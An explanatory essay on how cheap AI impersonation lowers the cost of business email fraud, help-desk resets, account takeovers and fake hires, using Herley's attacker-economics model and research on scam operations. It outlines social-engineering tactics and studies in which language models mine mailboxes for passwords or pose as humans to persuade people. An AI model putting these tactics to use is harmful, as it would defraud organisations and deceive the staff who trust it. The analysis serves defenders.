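# How Cheap AI Impersonation Changes the Economics of Insider-Style Attacks

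## What is an insider-style attack, and what has become cheap?

In an insider-style attack, an outsider uses the identity or access of someone the organisation trusts. The attacker might pose as the chief executive, a long-standing supplier, an employee who has lost a phone, or an invented job applicant. The aim is usually money. Sometimes the victim is tricked into paying the attacker directly. In other cases the attacker profits from access to computer systems, for instance by stealing data and demanding a ransom.

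Frauds of this kind are much older than generative AI. In its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI notes that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, and that the wide availability of the technology is new. Synthetic impersonation means posing as a real or invented person with AI-generated text, voice, video or documents. Microsoft (2026), in its annual Digital Defense Report, lists a lower cost of sophisticated capabilities among the main effects of AI on cybersecurity. The effect on these frauds depends on how large a share of the attacker's costs previously went into impersonation.

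### Real insiders and pretended ones

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, vendors and repair staff. An insider threat is the possibility that such a person will use their position to do harm, knowingly or not. CISA's types range from carelessness and accidents to deliberate betrayal, and include collusion, in which an outside criminal recruits a staff member.

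All of these involve a real insider who does something wrong. In an insider-style attack, the wrongdoer is an outsider, and the staff are among the people deceived. The two can overlap in a single incident. CISA's examples of accidental insider threats include an employee who opens an attachment in a fraudulent email, and sending that email can be an insider-style attack.

*A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, found no standard definition of the inside attacker. It distinguishes traitors, who are legitimate users abusing their own access, from masqueraders, who steal a legitimate user's identity and act under it. Insider-style attackers are, for most purposes, masqueraders. Someone who gets a job under a false name is harder to classify, because the organisation then gives them genuine credentials.

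The distinction affects an attacker's costs. A criminal who wants to use a traitor has to find a willing employee, pay them and rely on them to keep quiet, and most organisations have few candidates. A masquerader doesn't need a willing employee and can approach one organisation after another, but doesn't know how the person they are impersonating normally behaves. Ben Salem and colleagues observe that a thief with someone's card details does not know how the owner usually shops, which is why card companies can often spot the fraud even when the details are correct.

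Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-software company SailPoint, is less hopeful. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, he argues that once somebody is using legitimate credentials, it is extremely hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. The two views probably apply to different attacks, because an intruder who spends weeks inside a network produces plenty of behaviour to compare with the real user's, while a fraudster who wants one invoice paid may send only one email.

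### Four routes in

An attempt is one approach to one target, whatever its outcome. It is a successful compromise if it gives the attacker usable access or a payment.

Insider-style attacks rely on social engineering, which means deceiving people to get what would otherwise require a technical break-in. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term for tricking someone into revealing a password and for winning a person's trust to gain access or commit fraud. Phishing is social engineering by message. In one definition NIST lists, the message lures the user to a counterfeit sign-in page, and the attacker can use what the user types there to pose as that user on the real one.

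Four routes matter most for the economics:

- The false payment request is a message or call, apparently from an executive or a supplier, that gets staff to send money to an account the attacker controls.
- In an account takeover, the attacker obtains an employee's sign-in details and then works from inside the employee's real account.
- In a help-desk reset, the attacker contacts support staff as an employee in difficulty and gets them to replace the password or sign-in device of that employee's account.
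- The fraudulent hire is a person who gets a job under a false identity and receives equipment, access and a salary from the organisation itself.

The first of these is the core of what police call business email compromise (BEC), fraud that uses a forged or hijacked business identity to get an organisation to pay the wrong account or hand over data. The name is out of date, since the FBI definition now also covers phone numbers and virtual meeting applications. The routes can also reinforce one another. A false payment request is more convincing when it comes from a mailbox the attacker has taken over, because the sender's address is genuine.

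### Second factors and money mules

Two pieces of background explain why attackers bother to phone a help desk and why a successful deception does not by itself make them money.

The first is multi-factor sign-in. Anyone who learns a password can use it, so multi-factor sign-in requires a second proof, commonly a one-time code, a prompt to approve on a phone, or a physical key. According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), it can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. A stolen password alone is therefore much less useful than it was, and attackers have turned to the people who hold or issue the second proof.

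A joint advisory on the criminal group Scattered Spider, which the FBI and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia updated in July 2025, describes several ways of doing this. Members of the group posed as IT staff and asked employees for their one-time codes. They also posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset passwords and move the second factor to a device the group controlled. The copy published by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) also describes sending repeated approval prompts, which some employees eventually accept, and taking over a victim's phone number through the mobile carrier.

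Phishing-resistant sign-in protects against part of this list. It uses a cryptographic key tied to the device and to the real site, so the employee has no code to give away. But when an employee loses the device, a support worker on the phone has to decide whether the person asking for a replacement is who they claim to be, and the strength of the sign-in then depends on that worker's judgement.

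A money mule is a person whose bank account is used to pass on stolen money. Criminals use mules because a payment into an account in their own name would lead investigators to them. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime regulator, notes in its *money mule* definition that mules may move funds by bank transfer, in cash, through digital currency or through remittance services. Some mules do not know they are taking part in a crime. The FBI's *Money Mules* notice warns readers to refuse job offers that involve receiving company funds into a personal account, and to be suspicious when a romantic partner asks them to pass money on. The cash-out is the step that turns access or a diverted payment into money the attacker can keep. It is separate from the deception, so even a perfect imitation of a chief executive does not complete it.

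### What each kind of fake needs, and whose work it replaces

Generated text has the widest range of uses. It can supply the opening email, the replies to the victim's questions, and the same exchange in another language. Without it, a fraudster needs a translator or a fluent writer in the victim's language for every message. The FBI describes chat generators that quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive, and investment fraudsters who use AI to hold thousands of conversations, each of which seems unique to its recipient.

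These attacks use information about the target, much of which is public. The method in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses a person's public social media posts to write spear-phishing emails, which are phishing emails aimed at a particular individual. Models can collect and sort this information as well as write from it. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that generated messages for 600 members of the British Parliament and also covered the earlier step of choosing whom to approach from a large pool. Researching targets used to make personal targeting slow.

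A public social media profile may show who runs the accounts department, but not normally which invoice is due on Friday. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) argues that cheaper drafting does not make every message equally convincing. The study asked participants to judge messages with four increasing amounts of workplace detail, to find out which details help and which arouse suspicion. Useful details may have to come from inside the organization, and an attacker who has taken over a mailbox can read them there.

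A voice clone produces speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording. The length needed depends on the system. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for children, puts it at 3 to 10 seconds for modern systems. In *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026), Jessica Barker of the security firm Cygenta says 12 seconds, and sometimes as few as five. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used conversational recordings averaging 11.6 seconds. Listeners took a clone for the person it copied 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of the same speaker. A sample that long is easy to find for an executive who gives interviews, but there may be no public recording of a payroll clerk.

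Voice cloning replaces human mimics, who were so scarce that imitating a specific colleague by telephone was rarely practical. It also removes an attacker's foreign accent. The system in the children's speech paper supports over 600 languages, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes synthesis in real time or close to it, which a two-way conversation requires. A person or another program still has to decide how the voice should answer unexpected questions.

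Live face replacement puts another person's face on whoever is sitting in front of the camera during a video call. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that this takes only a single public photo, a consumer graphics card and minutes of setup. The software supplies the likeness, but a person still has to provide the movements and expressions for the whole call. That person also has to suit the target. Firc and colleagues matched their impostors to the target by gender and ethnic group, since a mismatch in either most reliably spoils the effect. Video therefore saves less labour than text does, which may be one reason why, as Barker told Page, attackers mostly use cloned voices and keep faked video for specific, high-value targets.

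Forged documents are the least studied of the four. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists identification documents, fake social profiles and voice clones among the things scammers generate with AI. Generating an image of a fake ID presumably takes little more than a name, a photograph and a genuine document to imitate, and it replaces work that required a forger with design skills. The image only helps where the person checking looks at a picture of the document, because an employer who confirms the details with the issuing authority is checking a record the forger has not altered.

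A fraudulent hire can draw on all four. An applicant needs a written history, identity papers and someone to appear on screen. The FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lip movements did not match the voice, or the sound of a cough was out of sync with the video. In its complaint data, these applicants generally appear to be seeking access to private computer networks, with little direct financial loss at the interview stage.

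### A manufacturer with 400 staff

A hypothetical manufacturer has 400 employees. In a year, 60 of its suppliers change their bank details, just over one a week. It outsources its IT help desk and hires some staff remotely, so managers first meet them on video calls.

These arrangements are neither unusual nor careless, but an impersonator could exploit each of them. The accounts team expects messages announcing new bank details, and a false one would arrive among 60 genuine ones. The team's best protection is the call-back check, in which staff confirm a request by contacting the supposed sender on a number already on file. The help desk agents work for another company and have probably never spoken to most of the 400 people they support, so an attacker who rings them hardly needs a cloned voice. A plausible manner and a few correct personal details would matter more. In remote hiring, the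 attacker may invent a person rather than imitate a real one, and the manager has only the documents and the interview to go on.

The manufacturer is also a modest target. According to the National Law Review, the Scattered Spider advisory describes attacks on large companies and their contracted help desks, where a skilled caller can hope for a large return on the time spent. A firm of 400 may have escaped such attacks because the likely return did not justify a skilled impostor's time. If software can now do much of the impostor's work, that protection weakens.

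Cheap impersonation does not necessarily make the firm profitable to attack. The attacker still has to learn which supplier is due a payment, reach an employee with the authority to make it, get past the call-back check, and move the money through mules before a bank stops it. Everyone involved also runs some risk of arrest. Which of these obstacles still limit the attacker when impersonation becomes cheap?

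## When does an attack on a particular target pay?

Most people and organisations have weak points that an impostor could use, yet in any one year most of them come to no harm. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, offered an economic explanation in a series of papers between 2010 and 2014. Criminals who want money have to make a profit across all the targets they try, including those that yield nothing, so many tricks that would work on a particular victim lose money when repeated across a population. For example, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Florêncio, notes that knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

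Every obstacle that protects the manufacturer with 400 staff affects this calculation by making an attempt either more expensive or more likely to fail.

### The attacker's accounts

Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), wrote the attacker's expected return as one formula:

E{R} = (d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C)·N

- N is the number of people or organisations the attacker could approach.
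- d is the victim density, the share of them that are viable targets and would yield a profit if attacked.
- G is the net gain from attacking a viable target, after the cost of the attack.
- C is the cost of attacking a target that yields nothing.
- tp, the true positive rate, is the share of viable targets that the attacker goes after.
- fp, the false positive rate, is the share of non-viable targets that the attacker goes after by mistake.

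The attacker therefore reaches d·tp·N viable targets, who bring in G each, and (1−d)·fp·N non-viable ones, who cost C each. Herley counts an attack as a failure if the thief obtains a bank password but can't move the money out irreversibly, so G already allows for the difficulty of cashing out. Wealth alone does not make a target viable either. The richest people in the world are easy to identify, but few criminals could get money out of them.

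The simplest strategy is to attack everyone. Both rates are then 1, and the return per target is d·G − (1−d)·C. It is positive when d·G is larger than (1−d)·C, and collecting the terms in d gives the break-even condition:

d > C / (G + C)

G is what remains after paying for the attack, so G + C is the total amount taken. An attacker who approaches everyone makes money if the share of targets who pay is larger than the cost of one attempt divided by the amount taken from one success.

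Suppose a successful attack nets $2,000. If an attempt costs $20 of a fraudster's time, the break-even density is 20/2,020, or about 1%, meaning at least one target in 101 has to be viable. If software cuts the cost to $0.20, the break-even density drops to about 0.01%, or one in 10,001. Attacking a population in which one firm in a thousand would pay loses money at the higher cost but is profitable at the lower one. These amounts are illustrative, though *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

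### Choosing whom to attack

Attackers can usually do better than approaching everyone. They can't see directly who is viable, but they can see clues, such as a person's job title or a company's size. Herley assumes that an attacker combines these clues into a single score for each target and approaches everyone above some cut-off.

With a strict cut-off, the attacker wastes little effort on duds but misses most of the viable targets. A looser cut-off catches more of both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each point represents one cut-off, with the share of viable targets caught on the vertical axis and the share of duds caught on the horizontal. If the clues are worthless, the graph is a straight diagonal, because catching 10% of the viable targets means catching 10% of the duds. The better the clues, the more the curve bulges towards the top left corner.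 It starts steep, since the attacker takes the surest prospects first, and flattens as the prospects get worse.

How far along the curve should a profit-seeking attacker go? Loosening the cut-off slightly adds a few viable targets, worth d·G times the rise in tp, and a few duds, costing (1−d)·C times the rise in fp. It pays to continue until the two amounts are equal, which happens where

slope of the curve = ((1−d)/d) · (C/G)

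If duds are common or expensive, the required slope is high, so the attacker stays near the start of the curve and approaches only near-certain targets. Cheap attempts lower the required slope, so the attacker moves far to the right and also approaches less certain targets.

One of Herley's example curves represents an attacker who scores a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The table applies that curve to a million targets, of whom 1,000 are viable and worth a net $2,000 each.

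| | Attempt costs $20 | Attempt costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Result of approaching everyone | loss of $18.0 million | profit of $1.80 million |
| Slope at the best cut-off | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| Targets approached at the best cut-off | about 15,000 | about 643,000 |
| Viable targets reached | 358 | 985 |
| Profit at the best cut-off | $0.42 million | $1.84 million |

The number of people approached rises about 43-fold while successes less than triple, so most of the extra attempts go to people who will never pay. The table also shows that careful selection is worth more when each attempt costs more. At $20 an attempt, it turns a large loss into a decent profit. At 20 cents, it adds about $40,000 to what the attacker would make by approaching everyone.

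Choosing targets well matters most when viable targets are rare, which is also when it is hardest to learn how. In another of Herley's examples, when the share of viable targets falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the number of victims falls almost 24-fold, because there are fewer viable targets and the attacker has to be choosier about whom to attack. According to Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), if one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the clues used to identify viable targets must be about 500 times as common among them as among other targets. An attacker may need to study hundreds of past victims to find such clues, but can't get that many victims without already having good clues.

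Cheap attempts make this trap easier to escape. Finding 300 viable targets by picking at random from the population in the table takes about 300,000 attempts and brings in $600,000. Those attempts cost about $6 million at $20 each but about $60,000 at 20 cents each, so at the lower price the attacker learns at a profit.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

An attack is scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. In Herley's notation, where C(N) is now the total cost of attacking N targets, C(2N) is far less than 2·C(N). For example, sending ten million spam emails costs hardly more than sending five million. Doubling the number of targets in a non-scalable attack doubles the cost.

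In the 2014 paper, Herley classes any attack that needs effort for each target as non-scalable. That includes spear phishing, because somebody has to research the target, and labour-intensive social engineering, because somebody has to talk to the target. By this definition, all insider-style attacks that relied on a tailored pretence were non-scalable, and the attackers were at a serious disadvantage.

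*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) measures the targeted attacker's handicap by comparing Carl, who runs scalable attacks, with Klara, who puts effort into each victim. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If Carl only broke even on it, he also spent $2,800. For the same money, Klara could give 386 people an hour of work each at the minimum wage, so Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people.

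Better persuasion alone doesn't close a gap of that size. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of recipients fell for generic phishing emails and 72% fell for targeted ones, 4.5 times as many. To match Carl, Klara has to make up the rest by finding richer victims. She therefore needs value to be concentrated, so that a few targets are worth far more than the average, and visible, so that she can tell which ones they are. Wealth meets both conditions, but choosing victims by wealth means ignoring nearly everybody. Fewer than 2% of people in the United States had above-average wealth when Herley was writing, and attacking anyone else would have lowered her returns.

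Outsiders can easily see how large a company is, which helps explain why skilled impostors have concentrated on large ones. But outsiders mostly can't see the details that decide whether an attack on a particular firm would pay, such as how carefully its accounts team checks a change of bank details.

Carl could also tailor his messages. That pays if the extra cost per message is less than the rise in the success rate multiplied by the value of a success. For the spam campaign, the limit was about $0.00002 per email, which ruled out any human involvement. For payment fraud, the limit is much higher. If tailoring raised the success rate from 1 to 4.5 in 10,000, and a success brought in $2,000, it would be worth paying up to 70 cents extra per message.

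Software can now do a good deal of research on targets for little money. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, for passwords and other secrets. The cheapest models did it for roughly $60 to $100, or less than 70 cents an employee. One model found twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms, although the tool cost only $1.50 to run. An attacker would first need access to the mailboxes.

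Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to have to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a tailored attack on a few, because people did the tailoring. If models do it, an attacker may be able to tailor attacks to millions. Their paper is about breaking into devices and software, but the argument applies fairly directly to impersonation.

It applies only to the steps that software takes over. Many attacks start out scalable but require manual work later. If a human has to make the final phone call, the cost of the attack still grows with the number of targets who get that far, and a fraudster who sends a hundred times as many opening messages may end up with more targets than they can call.

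### Why a scammer might want to put off sceptics

Herley's best-known argument is about that manual work. In the Nigerian letter scam, a stranger promises the reader a share of a fortune and then asks for fees in advance. Most readers recognise it at once. Yet 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named a different West African country. Why don't the scammers name a less notorious place?

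The opening email costs almost nothing per recipient. The expense begins when somebody replies, because the scammer then has to keep up a long correspondence. Herley therefore counts recipients as attacked only once they have entered into that correspondence. The false positives are people who play along for a while and then back out. If perhaps one person in 10,000 would ever send money, false positives can easily wipe out the profit. A preposterous email screens them out in advance, because only the most gullible people reply, and they are the most likely to send money. A more plausible email would bring in more replies and probably more victims, but the scammer would earn less.

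This may not be why scammers actually mention Nigeria. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a sympathetic critique, objects that Herley has no data on how often different letters succeed. It suggests instead that many of the scammers are Nigerian, learned the trade from friends and relatives for whom it had worked, and have local accomplices who can meet a victim who flies in to check. Herley's case would be stronger if many scammers elsewhere falsely claimed to be in Nigeria, but nobody seems to have looked for them.

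Later evidence from a different scam fits the economic point, which doesn't depend on the history of the letters. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations. These operations build a false romance or friendship with victims over weeks, then steer them into fake investments. Operators screened people early and dropped those who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. Earning trust took so much labour that they did it only for the best prospects.

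If a machine conducts the conversation, much of the reason for putting off sceptics disappears. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan made this argument in *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023). They wrote that the labour of persuading people had always limited scams, but one person with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of conversations in parallel. A subtler approach would then pay, because far more people will fall for a plausible stranger than for someone claiming to be the king of Nigeria. In the formula, C falls, the best cut-off moves to the right, and doubtful people become worth talking to. Manish Goregaokar, a guest on Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, suggests that people who felt safe because they would never believe a Nigerian prince should stop relying on that.

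To test whether a language model can persuade people, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange text messages for a week with two partners, one human and one a language model posing as a human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%, which in this small group means about ten people against four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have narrowed the gap. Installing an app for a friend is also a much smaller request than sending one's savings to a stranger.

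The same interviews suggest that in 2025 AI was still mostly assisting scam workers rather than replacing them. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did the opening and trust-building work, which is scripted and conducted in text. Everyone interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI daily, but mostly to polish, translate or draft messages that a person then sent. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than commercial models, though falling prices will tend to reverse that. Senior specialists kept the final stage, where the victim hands over the money, for themselves. As long as they do, a sceptic who drops out late still wastes their expensive time. But AI can now find the sceptics by talking to them, so the scammer no longer needs a silly letter to screen them out.

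Attackers who pose as a company's business contacts probably never had much use for implausible messages. A false supplier has to convince whoever handles the invoice. A sceptic in the accounts department can end the attempt by phoning the real supplier, and may spoil the next few by warning colleagues. In 2015, well before language models could write realistic, targeted scams, the paper *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* predicted that such scams would replace the kind that tips off its victims.

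### One attacker, known odds and money as the motive

The formula describes a single attacker who knows d, G and C and wants only profit. All three assumptions matter when impersonation becomes cheap.

Once one criminal can make an attempt for 20 cents, others soon can too. Rivals then approach the same viable targets, and the targets grow warier. Herley's 2010 paper describes a similar effect in the market for stolen data. Mass attacks produce more stolen bank credentials than criminals can use, because money mules are scarce, and the price of a credential falls. The right-hand column of the table assumes that 985 successes bring in $2,000 each, which would require enough mules to move nearly $2 million. G would probably fall as C did, and any one attacker would gain less than the table shows.

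Attackers also don't know their odds beforehand. Herley gives the example of an attacker who expects one target in 1,000 to be viable when the true figure is one in 10,000, overestimates the gain fivefold, and overestimates how well he can tell targets apart. His return is roughly a 7,000th of what he expected. Even an attacker with the right numbers may run out of money before he succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of going broke without a single success. Herley concludes that attackers with small budgets have to be far more cautious than the formula recommends. Cheap impersonation greatly weakens this restraint and lets amateurs survive a run of bad luck they could not have afforded before. At 20 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 buys 50,000 attempts, which makes complete failure at those odds almost impossible.

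Herley's 2014 paper treats attackers who aren't after money separately, because access itself is often their goal. Someone who wants a celebrity's password or a company's customer file succeeds by getting it and doesn't have to turn it into cash, so G has no sensible dollar figure. If the prize is priceless to the attacker, C/(G + C) shrinks towards zero and almost any target justifies the effort. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that talked its way into a series of well-known companies, sometimes seemed to want little beyond attention.

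State-backed groups are the more serious exception. Carlini and colleagues leave them out of their analysis, reasoning that such groups already have all the resources they need. This slightly overstates their resources, since even a state has a limited number of skilled people and has to decide what they work on. But it decides based on what it wants to know or disrupt, so an operation that loses money can still be a success. For such a group, cheap impersonation mainly saves staff time, which the group can spend on more targets at once.

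A firm's protection therefore depends on who might want to attack it. The manufacturer's modest size offers some protection if it makes garden furniture, but if it makes a component for a fighter aircraft, a foreign intelligence service would never have needed the attack to make money.

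## Who does the work in these crimes, and what can be bought?

A business email fraud usually takes several people with different skills, and some of them may be outside suppliers who charge for a single step. The formula for an attacker's return treats them all as one person who bears one cost per attempt. Synthetic impersonation replaces the people who do the writing and talking, which changes the economics much more if those people were scarce or expensive.

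### One diverted payment, job by job

Suppose a group wants to divert a payment that the manufacturer with 400 staff owes a supplier. Somebody has to choose the firm and find out who pays its bills, which takes patience more than skill. Somebody also has to get into a mailbox at the manufacturer or the supplier. The group could instead write from a similar-looking address, but then it would have to guess which invoices were due.

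The next task is to read the mailbox. In LSE's *How do the cybercriminals behind business email compromise fraud operate?* (2025), the criminologist Suleman Lazarus explains that fraudsters who control a mailbox often wait before they act, learning who deals with whom, who can reach sensitive information and how colleagues write to each other. A person used to have to do this for each mailbox, but the experiment on Enron's emails suggests that software can now search an employee's messages for less than a dollar.

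The group impersonates someone only after that. It emails new bank details in the supplier's usual tone, or makes a phone call, and the exchange may be over in minutes. By then it needs a bank account ready to receive the money and someone to pass the money on before the manufacturer or its bank notices. According to LSE, groups enlist money mules for this, often university students.

Moving the money seems to be the hardest of these jobs to reduce to standard instructions. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) analysed about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on a large dark-web forum. The median post about laundering drew four comments, compared with two for posts about forged documents or attacks on banks. One explanation they offer is that laundering problems differ in where the money comes from, which country it has to reach and how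 long the transfer can take.

Sundriyal and colleagues also looked at how far people specialise. They divided the communities into six kinds of work: technical tools, stolen data, fraud methods, forged identities, attacks on banks, and laundering. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% took part in only one. But accounts active in fewer than three kinds typically made two contributions and stopped within a day, so many of the apparent specialists were probably brief visitors. The 8.8% active in three or more kinds made almost half of all contributions.

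The paper's finding that forgers, bank fraudsters and launderers overlap less than chance would predict is also doubtful. The benchmark appears to treat all nine communities as equally popular, which makes small ones look isolated. The raw counts suggest more overlap than chance. Of the 2,065 accounts in the banking community, 259 (about 13%) also posted about laundering, compared with 7% of all accounts.

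### A crew without a fixed boss

*Cybercriminal networks and operational dynamics of business email compromise (BEC) scammers* (Lazarus, 2025) looks more closely at one working group through a member of Black Axe, which began as a student fraternity in Nigeria and grew into an international criminal organisation. The man was in custody in a Western country, accused of leading a fraud syndicate. Lazarus, an expert witness in the case, interviewed him in a series of four-hour sessions and analysed phone calls that investigators had tapped.

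Lazarus found no rigid hierarchy that fixed members' roles or earnings. Whoever had the most relevant skill at the time led and the others supported them, and these roles changed with each transaction. A group like this can adopt synthetic impersonation without reorganising. If software can write the fake supplier's messages, the member who used to write them can take another role, or the group can share the proceeds among fewer people.

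The defendant's account may be self-serving, since a man accused of leading a syndicate has an obvious reason to say that it has no leader. At first he gave Lazarus the same answers he had given the authorities, and he spoke more openly only after Lazarus showed that he understood how the man came to be arrested. The tapped calls are a useful check on his account because he made them before he was talking to a researcher. Still, this evidence covers only one network and can't establish how common such crews are.

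Other research is mixed. Researchers in Ivory Coast and Britain also failed to find hierarchies among online offenders, but phone-scam networks in Vietnam looked more like conventional criminal organisations. Lusthaus (2025) writes that many cybercriminals work in groups that could count as firms, such as the ransomware gangs behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya. *Scattered Canary* (2019), a report by the security company Agari, traces a West African group's growth over eleven years from advance-fee scams into a full business email fraud operation. The romance-scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied had divisions of hundreds of people.

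The type of work probably explains much of the difference. An operation that conducts thousands of similar conversations can employ people and train them for one stage. A crew that occasionally diverts a large payment has no steady work for a full-time impersonator. AI mainly cuts labor costs for the large operation, while it gives the small crew a skill its members may have lacked.

### Buying a step instead of doing it

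A group that lacks a skill can also buy it. In cybercrime-as-a-service, specialists sell or rent out single steps of a crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this trade developed. Early hackers built their own tools, and some later sold tools to less skilled people, who needed a lot of help to use them. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the result. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of the trade on anonymous online markets, notes that such outsourcing makes it easier for aspiring criminals to get started.

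Access brokers break into organisations or collect working sign-in details, then sell that access instead of exploiting it themselves. Related markets sell access to individual accounts in bulk. Sundriyal and colleagues mention one that had traded about 1.5 million compromised digital identities, for use in account takeovers and bank fraud, before the authorities seized it in 2023.

Brokers make the manufacturer's modest size less of a protection, because they can collect whatever access turns up and let buyers decide what is worth using. Someone who buys access to a mailbox at the manufacturer doesn't have to find a target or break in, and can read the invoices before deciding whether an attempt would be profitable.

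Outsourcing also has drawbacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) point out that a crime that depends on several suppliers is only as reliable as the weakest one. For example, if five independent specialists each deliver 90% of the time, all five deliver only 59% of the time. If the group can do two of the five jobs itself with software that always works, the chance that all five get done rises to 73%.

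Garg and Dev therefore expect AI to bring more of the work in-house, draw more people into cybercrime, and leave a few large organisations supplying everyone else. Their argument is theoretical and uses no data. The first prediction fits impersonation well, because a group with no fluent English speaker no longer has to find one it can trust. It doesn't fit the receiving accounts, which still have to exist at a real bank.

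### Why advertised prices mislead

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security firm's survey of the underground market, gives rough prices for AI services:

- Membership of the small, short-lived chatbot services starts at a few dozen dollars.
- One well-known fraud assistant cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in 2023.
- Professional-grade systems can cost thousands of dollars. Buyers at this level pay for a reliable operator and for connections to other criminal tools.

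At the low end of the market, criminals still mostly use free tools and stolen accounts on legitimate AI services. Rapid7 warns that prices are volatile, that some services are ordinary public models at inflated prices, and that others are scams. In a post that Hughes and colleagues quote, people claiming to have developed one of the best-known criminal chatbots wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get similar results for themselves.

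An advertised price is also only what a seller asks. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) examines this problem in the chat channels where criminals then traded stolen data. A buyer in such a market can't inspect the goods or complain to the police, so cheats thrive, and their presence acts as a tax on every purchase. If two out of three sellers of a $200 tool are cheats, a buyer spends $600 on average to get one that works. People who can trust each other avoid this tax by trading privately, which leaves the open market to newcomers, people without partners, and the cheats who prey on them.

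The goods that remain on open sale are easy to steal and hard to turn into money. Nobody who could easily empty a bank account holding $2,000 would sell the password for $20. A low price for a password, or for entry to a company, may therefore mean that it is hard to cash out. A broker may also sell cheaply because he is good at breaking in but has no money mules. Either way, the buyer still has to do the expensive part, which is turning the access into money.

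Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen a notable rise in scammers selling access to mainstream AI subscriptions they don't have. A price list for criminal AI is therefore a weak guide to what a competent group spends. Such a group may well use an ordinary subscription, since most of what it needs, such as a polite email about new bank details, looks like normal office work.

### How criminal businesses grow and stall

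Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, compare cybercriminals to the founders of technology start-ups. They divide the growth of a criminal business into six stages, which Hughes and colleagues also use. Applied to the false payment request, they look like this:

1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. Here, companies have to be willing to change a supplier's bank details on the strength of a message.
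2. **Barriers to entry** keep newcomers out. Fluent business English was one, and so was the nerve to make the phone call.
3. **Pathways to scale** let a trick that works once work many times. Software that reads mailboxes and drafts replies is a possible pathway.
4. **Bottlenecks** hold growth back. The supply of bank accounts that can receive a large payment without attracting attention is the obvious one.
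5. **Weak defence** lets the business continue. A firm that skips its call-back checks helps the attacker here.
6. **Saturation** ends the growth, as competing criminals use up the available victims or make them suspicious.

Cheap impersonation lowers the barriers and widens the pathways. It has little effect on the fourth stage unless it also helps criminals obtain accounts, and it may bring on the sixth stage sooner.

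Criminals also lack finance. Anderson and his colleagues wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security research blog, that a criminal gang can't raise venture capital for a new idea or sell shares. It has to pay for new products out of its profits, with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Hughes and colleagues conclude from conditions like these that real innovation is rare in the criminal underground and that most criminals adapt technology developed by others. This is evidence against criminals building their own advanced models, but not against their using somebody else's, since a gang can easily pay for a monthly subscription out of its profits.

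### What forum users do with AI

Hughes and colleagues wanted to know where AI had actually spread, and they imagined two extremes. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name taken from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang, and a single person can buy the whole package and run it for income. People still do some maintenance, and owners of rival packages compete for the same servers, infected computers and customers. In the more modest scenario, "Vibercrime", criminals adopt AI piecemeal. The name plays on vibe coding, the practice of describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. Skilled criminals work somewhat faster, newcomers produce a glut of fragile software, and the business makes money the same way as before.

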